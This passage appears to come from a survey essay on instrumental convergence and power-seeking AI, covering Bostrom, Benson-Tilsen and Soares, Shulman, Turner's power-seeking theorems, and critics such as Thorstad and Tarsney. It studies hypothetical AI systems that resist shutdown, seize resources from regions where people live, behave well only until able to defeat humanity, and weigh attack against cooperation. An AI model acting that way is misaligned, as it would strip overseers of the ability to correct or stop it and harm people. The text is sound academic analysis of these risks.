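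Discounting the future does not stop an agent from expanding either, because the agent discounts the resources gained and used in a future expedition by the same factor. At 5% a year, resources gained or used in 100 years count for less than 1% of what they would count for today, so an expedition that is worthwhile now will still be worthwhile then.

These claims are firmest for what Bostrom calls a singleton, an agent with no significant rivals that can decide policy for the whole world. He argues that an extremely wide range of final goals would lead a superintelligent singleton to acquire resources without limit. He is more cautious about agents with rivals. A latecomer may find that others already hold all the resources within reach. He also admits that nobody yet fully understands the strategic questions facing a superintelligence that is unsure whether others like it exist, and the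 answers may qualify his examples in important ways.

Eight years earlier, Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* had imagined a world full of such competitors, including uploads, which are human minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. He worries that competition will eliminate much of what makes life worthwhile, because agents that spend part of their resources on art, play or love will grow more slowly than agents that put everything into growth. In one scenario, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient standard modules, until the economy is full of complex activity but perhaps nobody is conscious.

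Suppose that two types start with equal resources. The first reinvests all its gains and grows by 10% a round, while the second spends a tenth of its gains on music and grows by 9%. Even if no musician gives up music, the musicians' share of total resources falls from 50% to about 29% after 100 rounds, and to about 0.01% after 1,000.

In the 2004 essay, Bostrom assumes many agents that copy themselves under no common authority, so selection acts on their final goals. In 2012 he mostly considers a single agent, which can keep whatever final goal it has because no other agent can outgrow it. A singleton that spent a tenth of its gains on music would lose only that tenth. Bostrom also discusses singletons in the 2004 essay as a possible remedy, arguing that under certain conditions only global coordination could prevent the fastest-growing types from displacing everyone else. His 2012 paper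 cites his work on singletons but not the 2004 essay.

### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), modeled a single agent that divides its resources among separate regions and whose total utility is the sum of the values of the regions' final states. At each step, the agent can choose to do nothing in a region. Its action in a region and the region's current state determine the region's next state and the resources the agent gets back. The agent halts after a finite number of steps. It carries out a strategy with the highest total utility among those for which it has enough resources at every step.

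"Resources" here include more than matter and energy. A machine that turns ore into steel counts as a resource, and so do the means of travelling to a distant region. The regions are independent, except that the agent can use resources extracted from one region to help it in another.

Suppose that people live in region h and that the agent is indifferent to h, so its utility is the same whatever state h ends up in. Let u be the highest utility it can get from the other regions without help from h. By the central theorem, every optimal strategy extracts something from h if three conditions hold. There must be a plan for h that preserves the resources it uses and produces new ones. Those new resources must be enough for a plan elsewhere that is worth more than u. The two plans must not need the same resources at the same time.

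An agent that cares a little about h may still extract resources from it. Let D be the largest difference that the state of h can make to the agent's utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that the agent will extract the resources if they support a plan elsewhere worth more than u + D. If u is 100 and D is 5, the agent will extract them for a plan worth 110, but might leave the region alone if the best such plan is worth 103.

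These theorems guarantee only that the agent extracts resources from a region at least once, not that it strips the region bare. For the stronger conclusion, Benson-Tilsen and Soares offer a toy example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell is a 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it a unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also use a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

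Suppose there are two regions of four cells each. The agent cares only about having 1s in the first, which reads 0000, and the people in the second like their cells to read 1010. If the agent kept to its own region, it could burn two cells to change the other two and score 2. If it burned all four of the people's cells instead, it could turn its own region into 1111 and score 4. The people would fare little better if the agent also cared about 1s in their region. It would set their cells to 1 or burn them, leaving at most one 0, so they would still lose the pattern 1010.

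Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this result against Tipler's argument from abundance. They estimate that sunlight brings about ten million joules a day to each square metre of land, and that living matter holds roughly a hundred million joules per square metre. Richer sources in space would not make an indifferent AI leave this energy alone, because it could collect energy in both places.

The model has limits that its makers acknowledge. Its agent always finds the best strategy available in the whole universe, so the theorems do not show when a machine with limited computing power would find the same opportunities. The agent also stands outside the regions it acts on, so the model can represent its death only by a makeshift rule, for example that the agent's actions have no effect once a certain region reaches a certain state. Self-preservation, the first item on Bostrom's list, therefore follows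 only if someone adds such a rule. Other agents can appear only as part of a region's behaviour, which the main agent has to be able to predict. Because the model has only one optimising agent, which leaves no successors, it cannot be used to study whether agents that take resources would become more common than agents that don't.

### Ethics as an attractor

Eight months after Omohundro's talk in Memphis, Mark Waser presented a rival account of what intelligent agents have in common. *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics* (Waser, 2008) claimed that ethics is an attractor in the space of intelligent behaviour. Cooperation and trade help with most goals, so by Omohundro's method they should count as convergent too. Waser suggested that human moral systems conflict because evolution left each of them incomplete and people then generalised them wrongly. His case combines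 rational-agent and evolutionary reasoning, since he treats morality both as useful to any intelligent agent and as something evolution was already producing.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares treat cooperation, like trade, as something their agent does only while it serves its goals. They expect cooperation to serve those goals only as long as the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Bostrom gives a similar warning about an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It may behave well for years because good behaviour serves its goal, then stop at once when it expects to get more digits by destroying the human species.

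This reply refutes the claim that intelligence alone guarantees ethical behaviour, but not Waser's claim about agents of similar strength that have to live with one another. The single-agent model is poorly suited to testing Waser's claim because it contains no such agents.

Carl Shulman had already examined the cases in between, where an AI might defeat humanity but can't count on it. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that the AI's choice depends on how the expected utility of cooperation compares with that of aggression, including the possibility of failure. If p is the chance that an attack succeeds, S the utility of success, F the utility of failure and C the utility of cooperation, the AI attacks only if

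p × S + (1 − p) × F > C

Suppose S is 100, F is 0 and C is 60. The AI attacks only if its chance of success is above 60%. An AI with a 50% chance is much less than half as dangerous as one that is certain to win, because it has no reason to attack. Shulman concludes that the drives are less threatening in such cases than the analysis of very powerful AIs suggests.

He proposes two ways to reduce the danger further if people can't make AI robustly safe. Designers could build systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy. If cooperation already gave the AI 95 units out of a possible 100, it would need a 95% chance of success before attacking. People could also make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what the AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

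Both proposals concern an individual AI's choice. In a population like the one in Bostrom's 2004 essay, an AI with small demands might buy less hardware and make fewer copies than a greedier one. Each satisfied AI would remain peaceful while its type became rarer, and comparing one agent's expected utilities would not reveal that decline.

### Rivals left for later and a single dominant AI

Neither Bostrom nor Benson-Tilsen and Soares explain why they leave out selection, but they do explain why they say little about rival agents. Bostrom considers the strategic questions too poorly understood, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave similarly powerful competitors to future work because their model can't handle them properly. These are the best-documented reasons for the narrow focus, but they explain only part of the omission, because a model of rational choice can include rivals without including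 inheritance or differences in how many successors agents leave.

Many early writers on AI risk also expected one system to end up far ahead of the rest. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon, Shulman and colleagues, starts from I. J. Good's 1965 proposal that machines able to improve themselves would quickly leave human intelligence far behind. Bostrom discusses an agent that becomes the first superintelligence and may gain a decisive advantage as a result.

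How likely this is depends on the speed of improvement as well as the size of the lead. If capability doubles every week, a project that is four weeks ahead is 16 times as capable as its nearest rival. If it doubles every year, a project that is one month ahead is only about 6% more capable. In the first case, there may soon be only one AI that matters, with no competing AIs for selection to act on.

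The texts document the expectation of a singleton, but it is an inference that this expectation led their authors to leave out selection. Bostrom's work supports the inference, since he made selection central when he wrote about many agents but left it out when he wrote about a singleton. Even so, a future singleton would be a poor reason to ignore selection altogether. Competing laboratories could copy successful designs and abandon others for years before any system pulled ahead, and this might affect what the winning system was like.

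### Corporations, nanodevices and goals that do not vary

Another possible reason is a stricter view of what evolution requires. In November 2007, the month in which Omohundro posted *The Basic AI Drives*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI criticised the idea that limited resources and competing replicators are enough for it. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, asks instead how much selection there is, and answers with Price's equation:

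Δz = cov(v, z)

Here z is a trait, Δz is the change in its average from one generation to the next, and v is relative fitness, which is the number of successors an individual leaves divided by the population's average. The covariance is large only if the trait and fitness both vary a good deal and vary together. Suppose half of a population has z = 1 and a relative fitness of 1.1, while the other half has z = 0 and a relative fitness of 0.9. The covariance is 0.05, so the average of z rises from 0.50 to 0.55. If the trait values of the two halves differ by only 0.001, the average rises by 0.00005. This form of the equation assumes that offspring inherit the trait faithfully.

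Yudkowsky thinks corporations inherit too little from their predecessors for selection to shape them much. They compete, go bankrupt and sometimes produce spin-offs, but much of a company's character comes from its leading officers, who can't be copied. If a company's descendants hardly resemble it after four generations, the effects of selection can accumulate for only about that long. DNA, by contrast, is copied with about one error per hundred million bases, so a gene with a 3% advantage can last the 768 generations that Yudkowsky says it needs to spread. Bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, but he credits human designers with nearly all of the complex features of the firms that remain.

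The imagined nanodevices, molecule-sized machines that build copies of themselves, have the opposite problem. They could copy themselves almost perfectly, and their designers could encrypt the building instructions so that one changed bit would scramble all of them. Selection would then have almost no heritable variation to act on. The devices might also run out of material too soon. Starting from one device of 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, their total mass would reach that of the Earth after only about 132 doublings, far fewer than 768 generations.

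The same argument might apply to AI goals if agents preserve their goals when they copy themselves, as Omohundro and Bostrom both give them reason to do. Selection could then act on a goal that persists through many copies. This is an inference that Bostrom does not draw. He remarks that software agents might copy themselves and swap memories and skills so freely that they resemble a "functional soup", in which it makes more sense to follow which goals persist than which bodies do. He uses the point to show that an agent may care more about its goals than about its own survival.

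Goal preservation only removes variation among the copies of a single agent. If ten companies build ten AIs with different goals, the population varies from the start, and careful copying means that each AI's copies inherit its goal. An AI whose goal led it to make more copies of itself would then spread.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post raised a different difficulty, which is that his conditions may be necessary for evolution to build complex structures, but a simple change can also matter. The commenter imagines nanobots with a circuit that stops them from replicating, and one mutant whose offspring lack it. If a million normal nanobots have stopped and the mutant line doubles each round, the mutants outnumber them after 20 rounds. A tendency to acquire resources may be more like the loss of this circuit than like an eye or a wing, because designers would already have supplied the planning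 ability and selection would only have to favour systems with weaker limits.

We can also only infer whether Yudkowsky's argument influenced the later papers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares belonged to the same institute as Yudkowsky and cite his work on human values, but they don't appeal to his case against evolution. Some biologists consider the neglect of evolution a mistake. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry, with the AI researcher Luc Steels, believe the debate still focuses too much on human-level intelligence. They argue that AI capable of evolving might be dangerous long before reaching that level.

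### The objection that AI never evolved

Leaving selection out also makes it easier to answer critics who think that only evolution produces a desire for power. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made this objection in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), published on Scientific American's blog network. They argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance because the two went together in primate history. In their view, intelligence is an adaptation like horns or claws and does not itself create a wish to dominate. They point to Asian elephants, which are among the most intelligent animals. The females live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Zador and LeCun argue that AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they did not need to evolve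 a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

Bostrom's 2012 paper and Benson-Tilsen and Soares's 2016 paper came before Zador and LeCun's argument, so they cannot have taken their form in order to answer it. At most, the wish to answer Zador and LeCun gave later writers a reason to keep that form. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares did want to answer other sceptics. They mention Steven Pinker and Mark Pagel, who in 2015 saw no reason to expect AI systems to work against human values, and they present their model partly as a way to settle such disagreements.

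Zador and LeCun's claim that intelligence can serve any goal is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, and his contrast between aliens and artificial minds already grants that an AI need not have an evolved instinct to survive. They disagree about what follows from this. The examples of elephants and horns are evidence that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for dominance, but the chess robot resists being unplugged without any such desire, because it can't win games once it is off. To answer Bostrom, Zador and LeCun would have to show that the goals people give to AI systems will not make staying on or acquiring resources useful, or that designers will reliably counteract any resulting tendency to seek them. They mention Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being, but don't explain how to build a machine that obeys it.

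One can therefore predict the drives by reasoning about a single agent with a given goal, even if AI never evolved. Later theorems about Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice, lead to the same kind of prediction. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks disputes the premise that AI does not evolve, arguing that natural selection may act on AI systems once they compete and vary.

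## What the power-seeking theorems prove about optimal agents

Omohundro and Bostrom claimed that staying in operation and acquiring resources would serve most goals, but neither counted the goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) did so within a standard mathematical model of choice in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They proved that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, avoiding shutdown is best for most goals. They cite Zador and LeCun among those who suspect that the worry about such behavior comes from attributing human instincts to machines. They instead attribute the behavior to the structure of the agent's options, which would be the same however the agent came to exist.

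### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) represents an agent that makes one choice after another. It has five parts:

- States are the situations the agent can be in.
- Actions are the choices open to it in each state.
- Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, which depends only on the present state and action.
- The reward function R assigns a number to each state.
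- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward one step later compared with the same reward now.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. If the agent starts in state s₀ and its policy takes it through s₁, s₂ and so on, the value of the policy is

V = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

averaged over the possible paths if chance plays a part. An optimal policy has the highest value available from every state. The reward function here stands for the agent's goal.

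A small MDP can model the chess robot's choice. At the start, the robot can let its owner switch it off, which puts it in the state "off" for ever, or it can prevent this and reach a junction, where it chooses whether to play chess, play checkers or prove theorems for ever. If chess has a reward of 1, every other state has 0, and γ is 0.9, then staying on is worth 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 8.1, while "off" is worth 0. If "off" has the only reward instead, letting the owner switch it off is worth 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 9. Although a robot that is off collects nothing, "off" can have a reward because the reward only expresses how highly a future in which the robot is off ranks under the goal.

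Turner and colleagues keep the states, actions and transitions fixed, vary the rewards, and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

### Power as average optimal value

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The best value an agent can get from a state under one reward function measures its ability to achieve that one goal, so they average this value over many reward functions:

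POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the value of an optimal policy from state s, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from some distribution D. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1, since the total value of an endless future then grows without limit.

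If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, the power of "off" is 1/2, the average of one such number. At the junction the robot can pick the best of three lasting states, and the best of three such numbers averages 3/4. Preventing the shutdown therefore leads to a state with more power, and Turner and colleagues call such an action power-seeking.

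Under this definition, money gives an agent power because it serves many goals, and an open door does so for the same reason. The definition does not refer to matter, energy or control over people. The amount of power also depends on D. If D assigns all its probability to the reward function that values only "off", then "off" is the most powerful state.

### One goal in four

Power is an average value, so it does not measure how often an action is optimal. Turner and colleagues measure this with an action's optimality probability, which is the probability that a reward function drawn from D makes the action optimal.

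The robot does best to be switched off if

R(off) > (1 − γ) × R(junction) + γ × M

where M is the highest of the three rewards for chess, checkers and theorems. A very patient robot has a γ close to 1, so the single step it spends at the junction hardly matters, and "off" wins only if it has the highest of the four lasting rewards. When the rewards are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, each of the four is equally likely to be the highest. "Off" is therefore best for one goal in four.

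A less patient robot, with a lower γ, is more likely to accept shutdown. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability that "off" is optimal is 1/2 − γ/4, which is 27.5% for γ = 0.9 and 37.5% for γ = 0.5. At γ = 0 the robot cares only about the next state, so it is equally likely to prefer "off" or the junction. The robot tends to stay on because of what it can do later. Omohundro's argument similarly needs a goal that depends on the future.

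### The meaning of "most"

Engineers don't draw rewards independently at random, so Turner and colleagues wanted a result that holds for any distribution, including one that gives a single reward function probability 1. They get it by shuffling which states receive which rewards. For example, the rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 can go to the four lasting states in 24 ways. In six of these, "off" gets the 3, and a patient robot lets its owner switch it off. In the other 18, it stays on.

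The set of all such rearrangements is an orbit. When Turner and colleagues write that one action is optimal for "most" reward functions, they mean that in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour that action as strictly favour the alternative, so at least half the members favour it or are neutral. If D is a distribution over reward functions, they rearrange the whole distribution. A distribution with independent, identically distributed rewards is unchanged by any rearrangement, so its orbit has only one member, and the inequality holds for that distribution, not just for most members of an orbit.

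The theorem guarantees only one half, rather than the three quarters in the example, because it also covers cases where the two sets of options are the same size. It counts every rearrangement equally, but Turner and colleagues point out that some may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. If a designer has given "off" the reward of 3, the robot will accept shutdown, even though 18 rearrangements favour staying on.

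The theorems also assume a symmetry in the environment. To compare two actions, Turner and colleagues describe each possible future by how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. One set of futures contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every future in the second set into a future in the first. Suppose the futures after action a contain a copy of the futures after action b, and the agent can reach the states that follow each action only by taking that action. Then a is optimal for most reward functions at every discount factor.

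This condition is strict, and the chess robot's environment doesn't meet it. The robot reaches "off" in one step but needs two to reach chess, so no swap of labels makes the two futures match. If the robot could also stay at the junction for ever, the condition would hold. Turner and colleagues prove a more widely applicable result for agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future, where the first few steps don't count. Such agents tend not to end up in any particular state where they could stay for ever, provided they could reach another such state. A robot can pause in the middle of a room and then move on, but it can't leave shutdown. Agents that tend not to end up shut down must therefore tend to avoid shutdown completely. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where a player that moves toward a ghost reaches one final screen, while a player that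 survives can reach thousands of other lasting outcomes.

Two states have almost equal power if the agent can step back and forth between them. With rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 for γ = 0.99. Power-seeking in this model therefore mainly concerns choices the agent can't undo.

An action that leads to more power can also be suboptimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3. Yet with random rewards, going north-east is optimal for two goals in three. This can happen because power depends on the agent's average gain across goals, so a large gain for a minority of goals can raise power without making the action optimal for most. The example also shows that the link between power and optimality is not true by definition. Turner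 had conceded in an early correction, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, that one link in his first results was "a bit tautological" because both sides depended on the same variable.

### Choosers that do not optimise

An optimal policy may be far beyond what a real agent can find. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues consider an agent that must find two useful actions among 10 to the power 10¹⁰. It has the power to reach two further outcomes only in the sense that anyone can pick the winning lottery ticket. The paper therefore defines a second measure of power, based on the policy the agent would actually follow for each goal. With rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1, this measure gives the agent a power of 1/2 when it acts at random, 3/4 when it can reach three of the five final states, and 5/6 when it can reach all five.

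In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped optimality from the theorem. They replaced it with retargetability, which means that changing a decision procedure's settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In the example, the settings are the rewards. Whenever the rewards lead the robot to "off", swapping the reward for "off" with the reward for chess, checkers or theorems leads it to stay on. Applying these three swaps to the six assignments that favour "off" gives 18 different assignments that favour staying on. More generally, Turner and Tadepalli proved that if n swaps always redirect the choice, remain within the permitted settings and never produce the same assignment twice, then at least n/(n + 1) of each orbit favours the larger set or is neutral. With n = 3, this gives the three quarters that the 2019 theorem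 could not guarantee.

The rule covers many ways of choosing:

| How the robot chooses | Result over the 24 assignments of 3, 2, 1 and 0 |
|---|---|
| Takes the outcome with the highest reward | Stays on in 18 |
| Takes the outcome with the lowest reward | Stays on in 18 |
| Picks at random among outcomes worth at least 2 | Stays on in 12; an even chance of either in the other 12 |
| Picks any outcome at random | Stays on with a probability of 3/4 in all 24 |

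The last robot still needs some skill, because choosing a final outcome at random is different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare it to driving to a random destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. The theorem doesn't apply to a robot that always picks "off", whatever the rewards, because that robot isn't retargetable.

The idea that only the optimality strand survived in the formal work therefore needs qualifying, because the later theorems also cover agents that settle for good enough, agents that choose at random and agents that seek out what they rate worst. They apply to many more agents than Omohundro's argument does, but they explain less about each, because they no longer imply that the agent takes power as a means to something it wants. A robot that picks the lowest reward stays on in 18 cases because three of the four outcomes require it to be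 on, not because survival serves its goal. Both kinds of theorem involve a single chooser and a count over its possible goals.

Turner and Tadepalli suggest that more capable learning systems will be easier to retarget. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure in a series of rooms. An early deep-learning algorithm, DQN, never learned to leave the first room, so no change in the rewards could send it elsewhere. An algorithm that can explore the neighbouring rooms may stay in the first room for a key or leave it to fetch a sword, depending on which has the higher reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that the same will hold for real-world agents, which must be able to carry out a plan for avoiding shutdown before any reward can lead them to avoid it.

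### Goals that survive training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) count only goals that fit the agent's training, because training doesn't select a goal from all possible reward functions. A goal is training-compatible if the agent acted optimally for it in every training state. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so reaching the coin and reaching the end both fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

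Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue. They assume that it can't reach any training state from there. The rewards of all the states ahead of it, including shutdown, can therefore vary without changing how it would have behaved in training. If a goal makes shutdown best, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting makes continuing best. With n such states and a high enough discount factor, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with training in each orbit lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

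In the chess robot's environment, n is 3 and any discount factor above 1/2 is high enough, so the bound is again three quarters. The actual share is much higher, because the agent in this model collects the reward for shutdown only once, whereas in the earlier example it collected the reward at every step it stayed off. With random rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, "off" is the best choice for only about one goal in 15,000, compared with 27.5% in the earlier example. The difference comes entirely from whether the agent can keep collecting reward while it is off, so neither figure is a forecast about real machines.

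Krakovna and Kramar still assume an optimal agent, but one that is optimal for the goal it learned rather than for the reward its trainers used. They also assume that training gives the agent a goal, and that this goal is drawn at random from the compatible set. The assumption about unreachable training states may be the most important. If the agent had encountered shutdown during training, its reward for shutdown would no longer be free to vary, and the proof would fail. Training could then have led the agent either to avoid shutdown or to accept it.

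### Rivals, copies and a changing mix of goals

These theorems use only states, actions, transitions, a discount factor, a reward function or other setting, and a way of choosing. The selection argument needs several things that the theorems do not include.

| What the selection strand uses | Nearest part of the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | The transition probabilities | Other agents can affect what happens next, but they have no goals or choices of their own |
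| Copying | A state in which copies exist | The model follows one agent and doesn't count how many there are of each type |
| Inheritance | The reward function | It stays fixed for one agent and never passes to another |
| A changing mix of goals | The distribution D | A goal's share doesn't rise or fall with the success of agents that have it |

In the four-outcome example, a quarter of the possible robots accept shutdown. That fraction is the same after a thousand steps, when all of those robots are off, because it is a share of possible goals rather than of robots still running. The model contains nothing that could be used to work out which robots are still running.

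Turner and colleagues mention evolution once, in their survey of related work. They list convergent evolution, in which unrelated species independently evolve features such as flight, alongside paths of economic accumulation that many plans share and image networks that all learn to detect edges. They use evolution as a comparison, and no theorem depends on it. Omohundro had tried to explain how agents become rational. Turner and colleagues instead treat optimal policies as a reasonable formal stand-in for highly intelligent agents, and note that reinforcement learning research aims to bring learned policies closer to the optimum.

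The absence of rivals matters even for claims about a single agent. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents, but they don't prove it, and they write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes power from others. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), software tools that Harris of Gladstone AI released in 2022 measure the incentives in small simulated worlds, including some with several agents. This fills the first row of the table but not the other three, because agents can compete for a whole simulation without leaving successors.

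Because the reward function can't change, the theorems also prove nothing about whether an agent would protect its goals. Philosophers disagree about this drive. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a third author, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds that it does bias an agent toward preserving them.

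### From possible goals to actual agents

The theorems support the claim that most possible goals would lead to a drive. Most criticism concerns whether that claim holds for the systems people actually build.

Turner has raised one of these criticisms himself. In a footnote to their paper, he and Tadepalli warn that "reward function" is a loose term for what a trained agent wants. Many training methods use reward to adjust the network, and the resulting network need not try to maximise reward in new situations. A theorem about what is optimal for a reward function may therefore not describe the agent trained with it. Krakovna and Kramar accept this point and replace the reward function with a learned goal, but the agent must still pursue that goal as consistently as it would a reward function.

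The philosopher Thorstad argued in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the leading theorems face five challenges. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) concentrates on three of them. He disputes the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. An agent can find power useful without thinking it worth a catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

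Thorstad first objects that avoiding shutdown doesn't show that a machine would try to disempower us. It only helps to answer people who say that we could simply turn off a machine that was trying. This is a fair objection to the catastrophic conclusion, but it doesn't affect Omohundro's narrower claim, since resisting shutdown was one of the drives he wanted to establish.

The second objection is a thought experiment in which engineers replace the single "off" state with nine connected states that he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave, and does nothing there except count sheep. A patient agent with independent random rewards now has 12 lasting states to choose from, nine of them in Dreamland, so it enters Dreamland for three goals in four. The counting argument used to predict resistance to shutdown therefore also implies that most agents would choose to do nothing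 but count sheep.

A defender can reply that a sensible agent would see no important difference between nine ways of counting sheep. If it gives all nine the same reward, the probability that it enters Dreamland returns to one in four. But as Thorstad points out, this reply gives up the assumption that every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally. The share of goals that favour survival then depends on which differences between outcomes the agents care about, and the theorems don't determine that. This problem doesn't affect the original chess robot, which has a reason to avoid Dreamland because there is no chess there, regardless of how many other goals favour survival.

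Thorstad's third objection is that rearranged goals have no influence on the agent. He imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less. Most rearrangements of its values would make it resist shutdown, but it acts on the values it has. The theorem helps predict the agent's behavior only if the agent could easily have had those other values. He compares this with his own preference for helping an old lady across the street over robbing her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but that doesn't make it likely that he would have grown up wanting to harm her.

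The importance of this objection depends on how closely training controls an agent's goals, which Thorstad says the model doesn't represent. He thinks systems trained on a wide range of human text are unlikely to acquire wildly wrong goals. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave moral reasons. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do when it could act, but the example shows that current systems don't acquire their goals by a random shuffle. Krakovna and Kramar's result covers the opposite extreme, where training leaves the agent's goals in the new situation completely open. Real agents presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, and only evidence about training can show where.

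### Random desires in decision theory

Gallow and Tarsney keep the idea of random goals but drop the MDP. Gallow asks which choices instrumental rationality favours when an agent's desires are chosen at random. He finds a bias toward preserving desires and another toward choices that leave less to chance.

A small calculation shows how such a bias can arise. An agent can choose outcome W for certain, outcome X for certain, or an even chance of Y or Z. If the value of each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, the gamble's expected value is the average of two such numbers, so it tends to lie near the middle and is less often the highest of the three. The gamble is best for about 29% of goals and each certain outcome for about 35%, so the agent tends to prefer certainty even though it has no dislike of risk.

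According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds some tendency to keep options open, but doesn't think this supports the usual fears. Disempowering humans might close options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. But a very capable agent may have more options without people who can interfere with it. Which effect is larger depends on the goal and the situation, which supports Gallow's view that the argument needs more assumptions about the agents. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* similarly argues that Bostrom needs to explain what it takes for a means to promote a goal.

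In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original thesis. He considers the earlier theorems too narrow because most assume a discounted sum of rewards, while Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem assumes a world of separate regions. His agent faces a finite decision tree that branches at the agent's choices and at chance events, and each path ends in an outcome. The agent maximises expected utility and may rank the outcomes in any way. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney picks its utility function at random, in a way that treats all outcomes alike and rules out no ranking.

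If one option leaves open everything that another does, it is at least as good for every utility function, so the two can be compared without counting utility functions. Omohundro's derivation of the resource drive relies on the same monotonicity. Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal in several senses of differing strength. But he proves that no such goal can rank all of an agent's options, so in many situations the thesis can't be used to predict what an agent will do without knowing something about what it wants.

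Ignorance of an agent's goal doesn't settle which option has more power, because assumptions that treat all outcomes alike can still rank the options differently. Suppose option a gives outcome X for certain, and option b gives an even chance of Y or Z. If agents usually want just one outcome and are indifferent between the other two, that outcome is Y or Z two times in three, so b is better more often. If agents usually want to avoid just one outcome and are content with the other two, that outcome is Y or Z two times in three, so a is better more often.

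Tarsney expects better predictions for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could choose freely among 100 outcomes with random values between 0 and 1 would get 0.99 on average, while one that could choose among 10 would get 0.91. If an agent with 10 outcomes tries for 100, and failure would leave it with a single random outcome, the attempt is worthwhile on average only if its chance of success is above about 83%, so a weak agent has reason to settle for its 10. This is Shulman's comparison between cooperation and attack, averaged over goals.

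Neither Tarsney nor Thorstad regards the matter as settled. Tarsney doesn't defend the whole argument for catastrophe and thinks it unclear how hard alignment will be, while Thorstad calls for more substantive assumptions about how agents learn and what they want. Tarsney's results also assume that agents maximise expected utility. In a footnote, he doubts that optimisation processes will produce such agents by eliminating those open to sure losses, as Omohundro argued competition would.

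## The evolutionary argument on its own

The evolutionary argument is about how many agents of each type there are, which the power-seeking theorems don't track. Omohundro used competition mainly to explain why agents become rational, but other writers have used it to predict directly that agents will expand and take resources.

### Colonists at the frontier

Nine years before Omohundro's first talk on AI drives, Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) used selection to predict how a civilisation would spread between the stars. In his model, colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources, and launch "seeds" toward other oases. Many seeds fail on the way. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each one goes to the first seed to arrive. Hanson also assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies are free to act on them, and that the process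 has gone on long enough for the fastest colonists to be at the front.

Let N be the number of seeds a colony launches, and A the number it has to launch for one to survive the journey on average. The expected number of surviving seeds per colony is then

G = N / A

A colony that stays longer at its oasis can produce more seeds. If G is above 1 at the frontier, some colonists could leave a little earlier with fewer seeds and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and form a new frontier. The strategy that remains at the front is therefore the fastest one that keeps G at 1.

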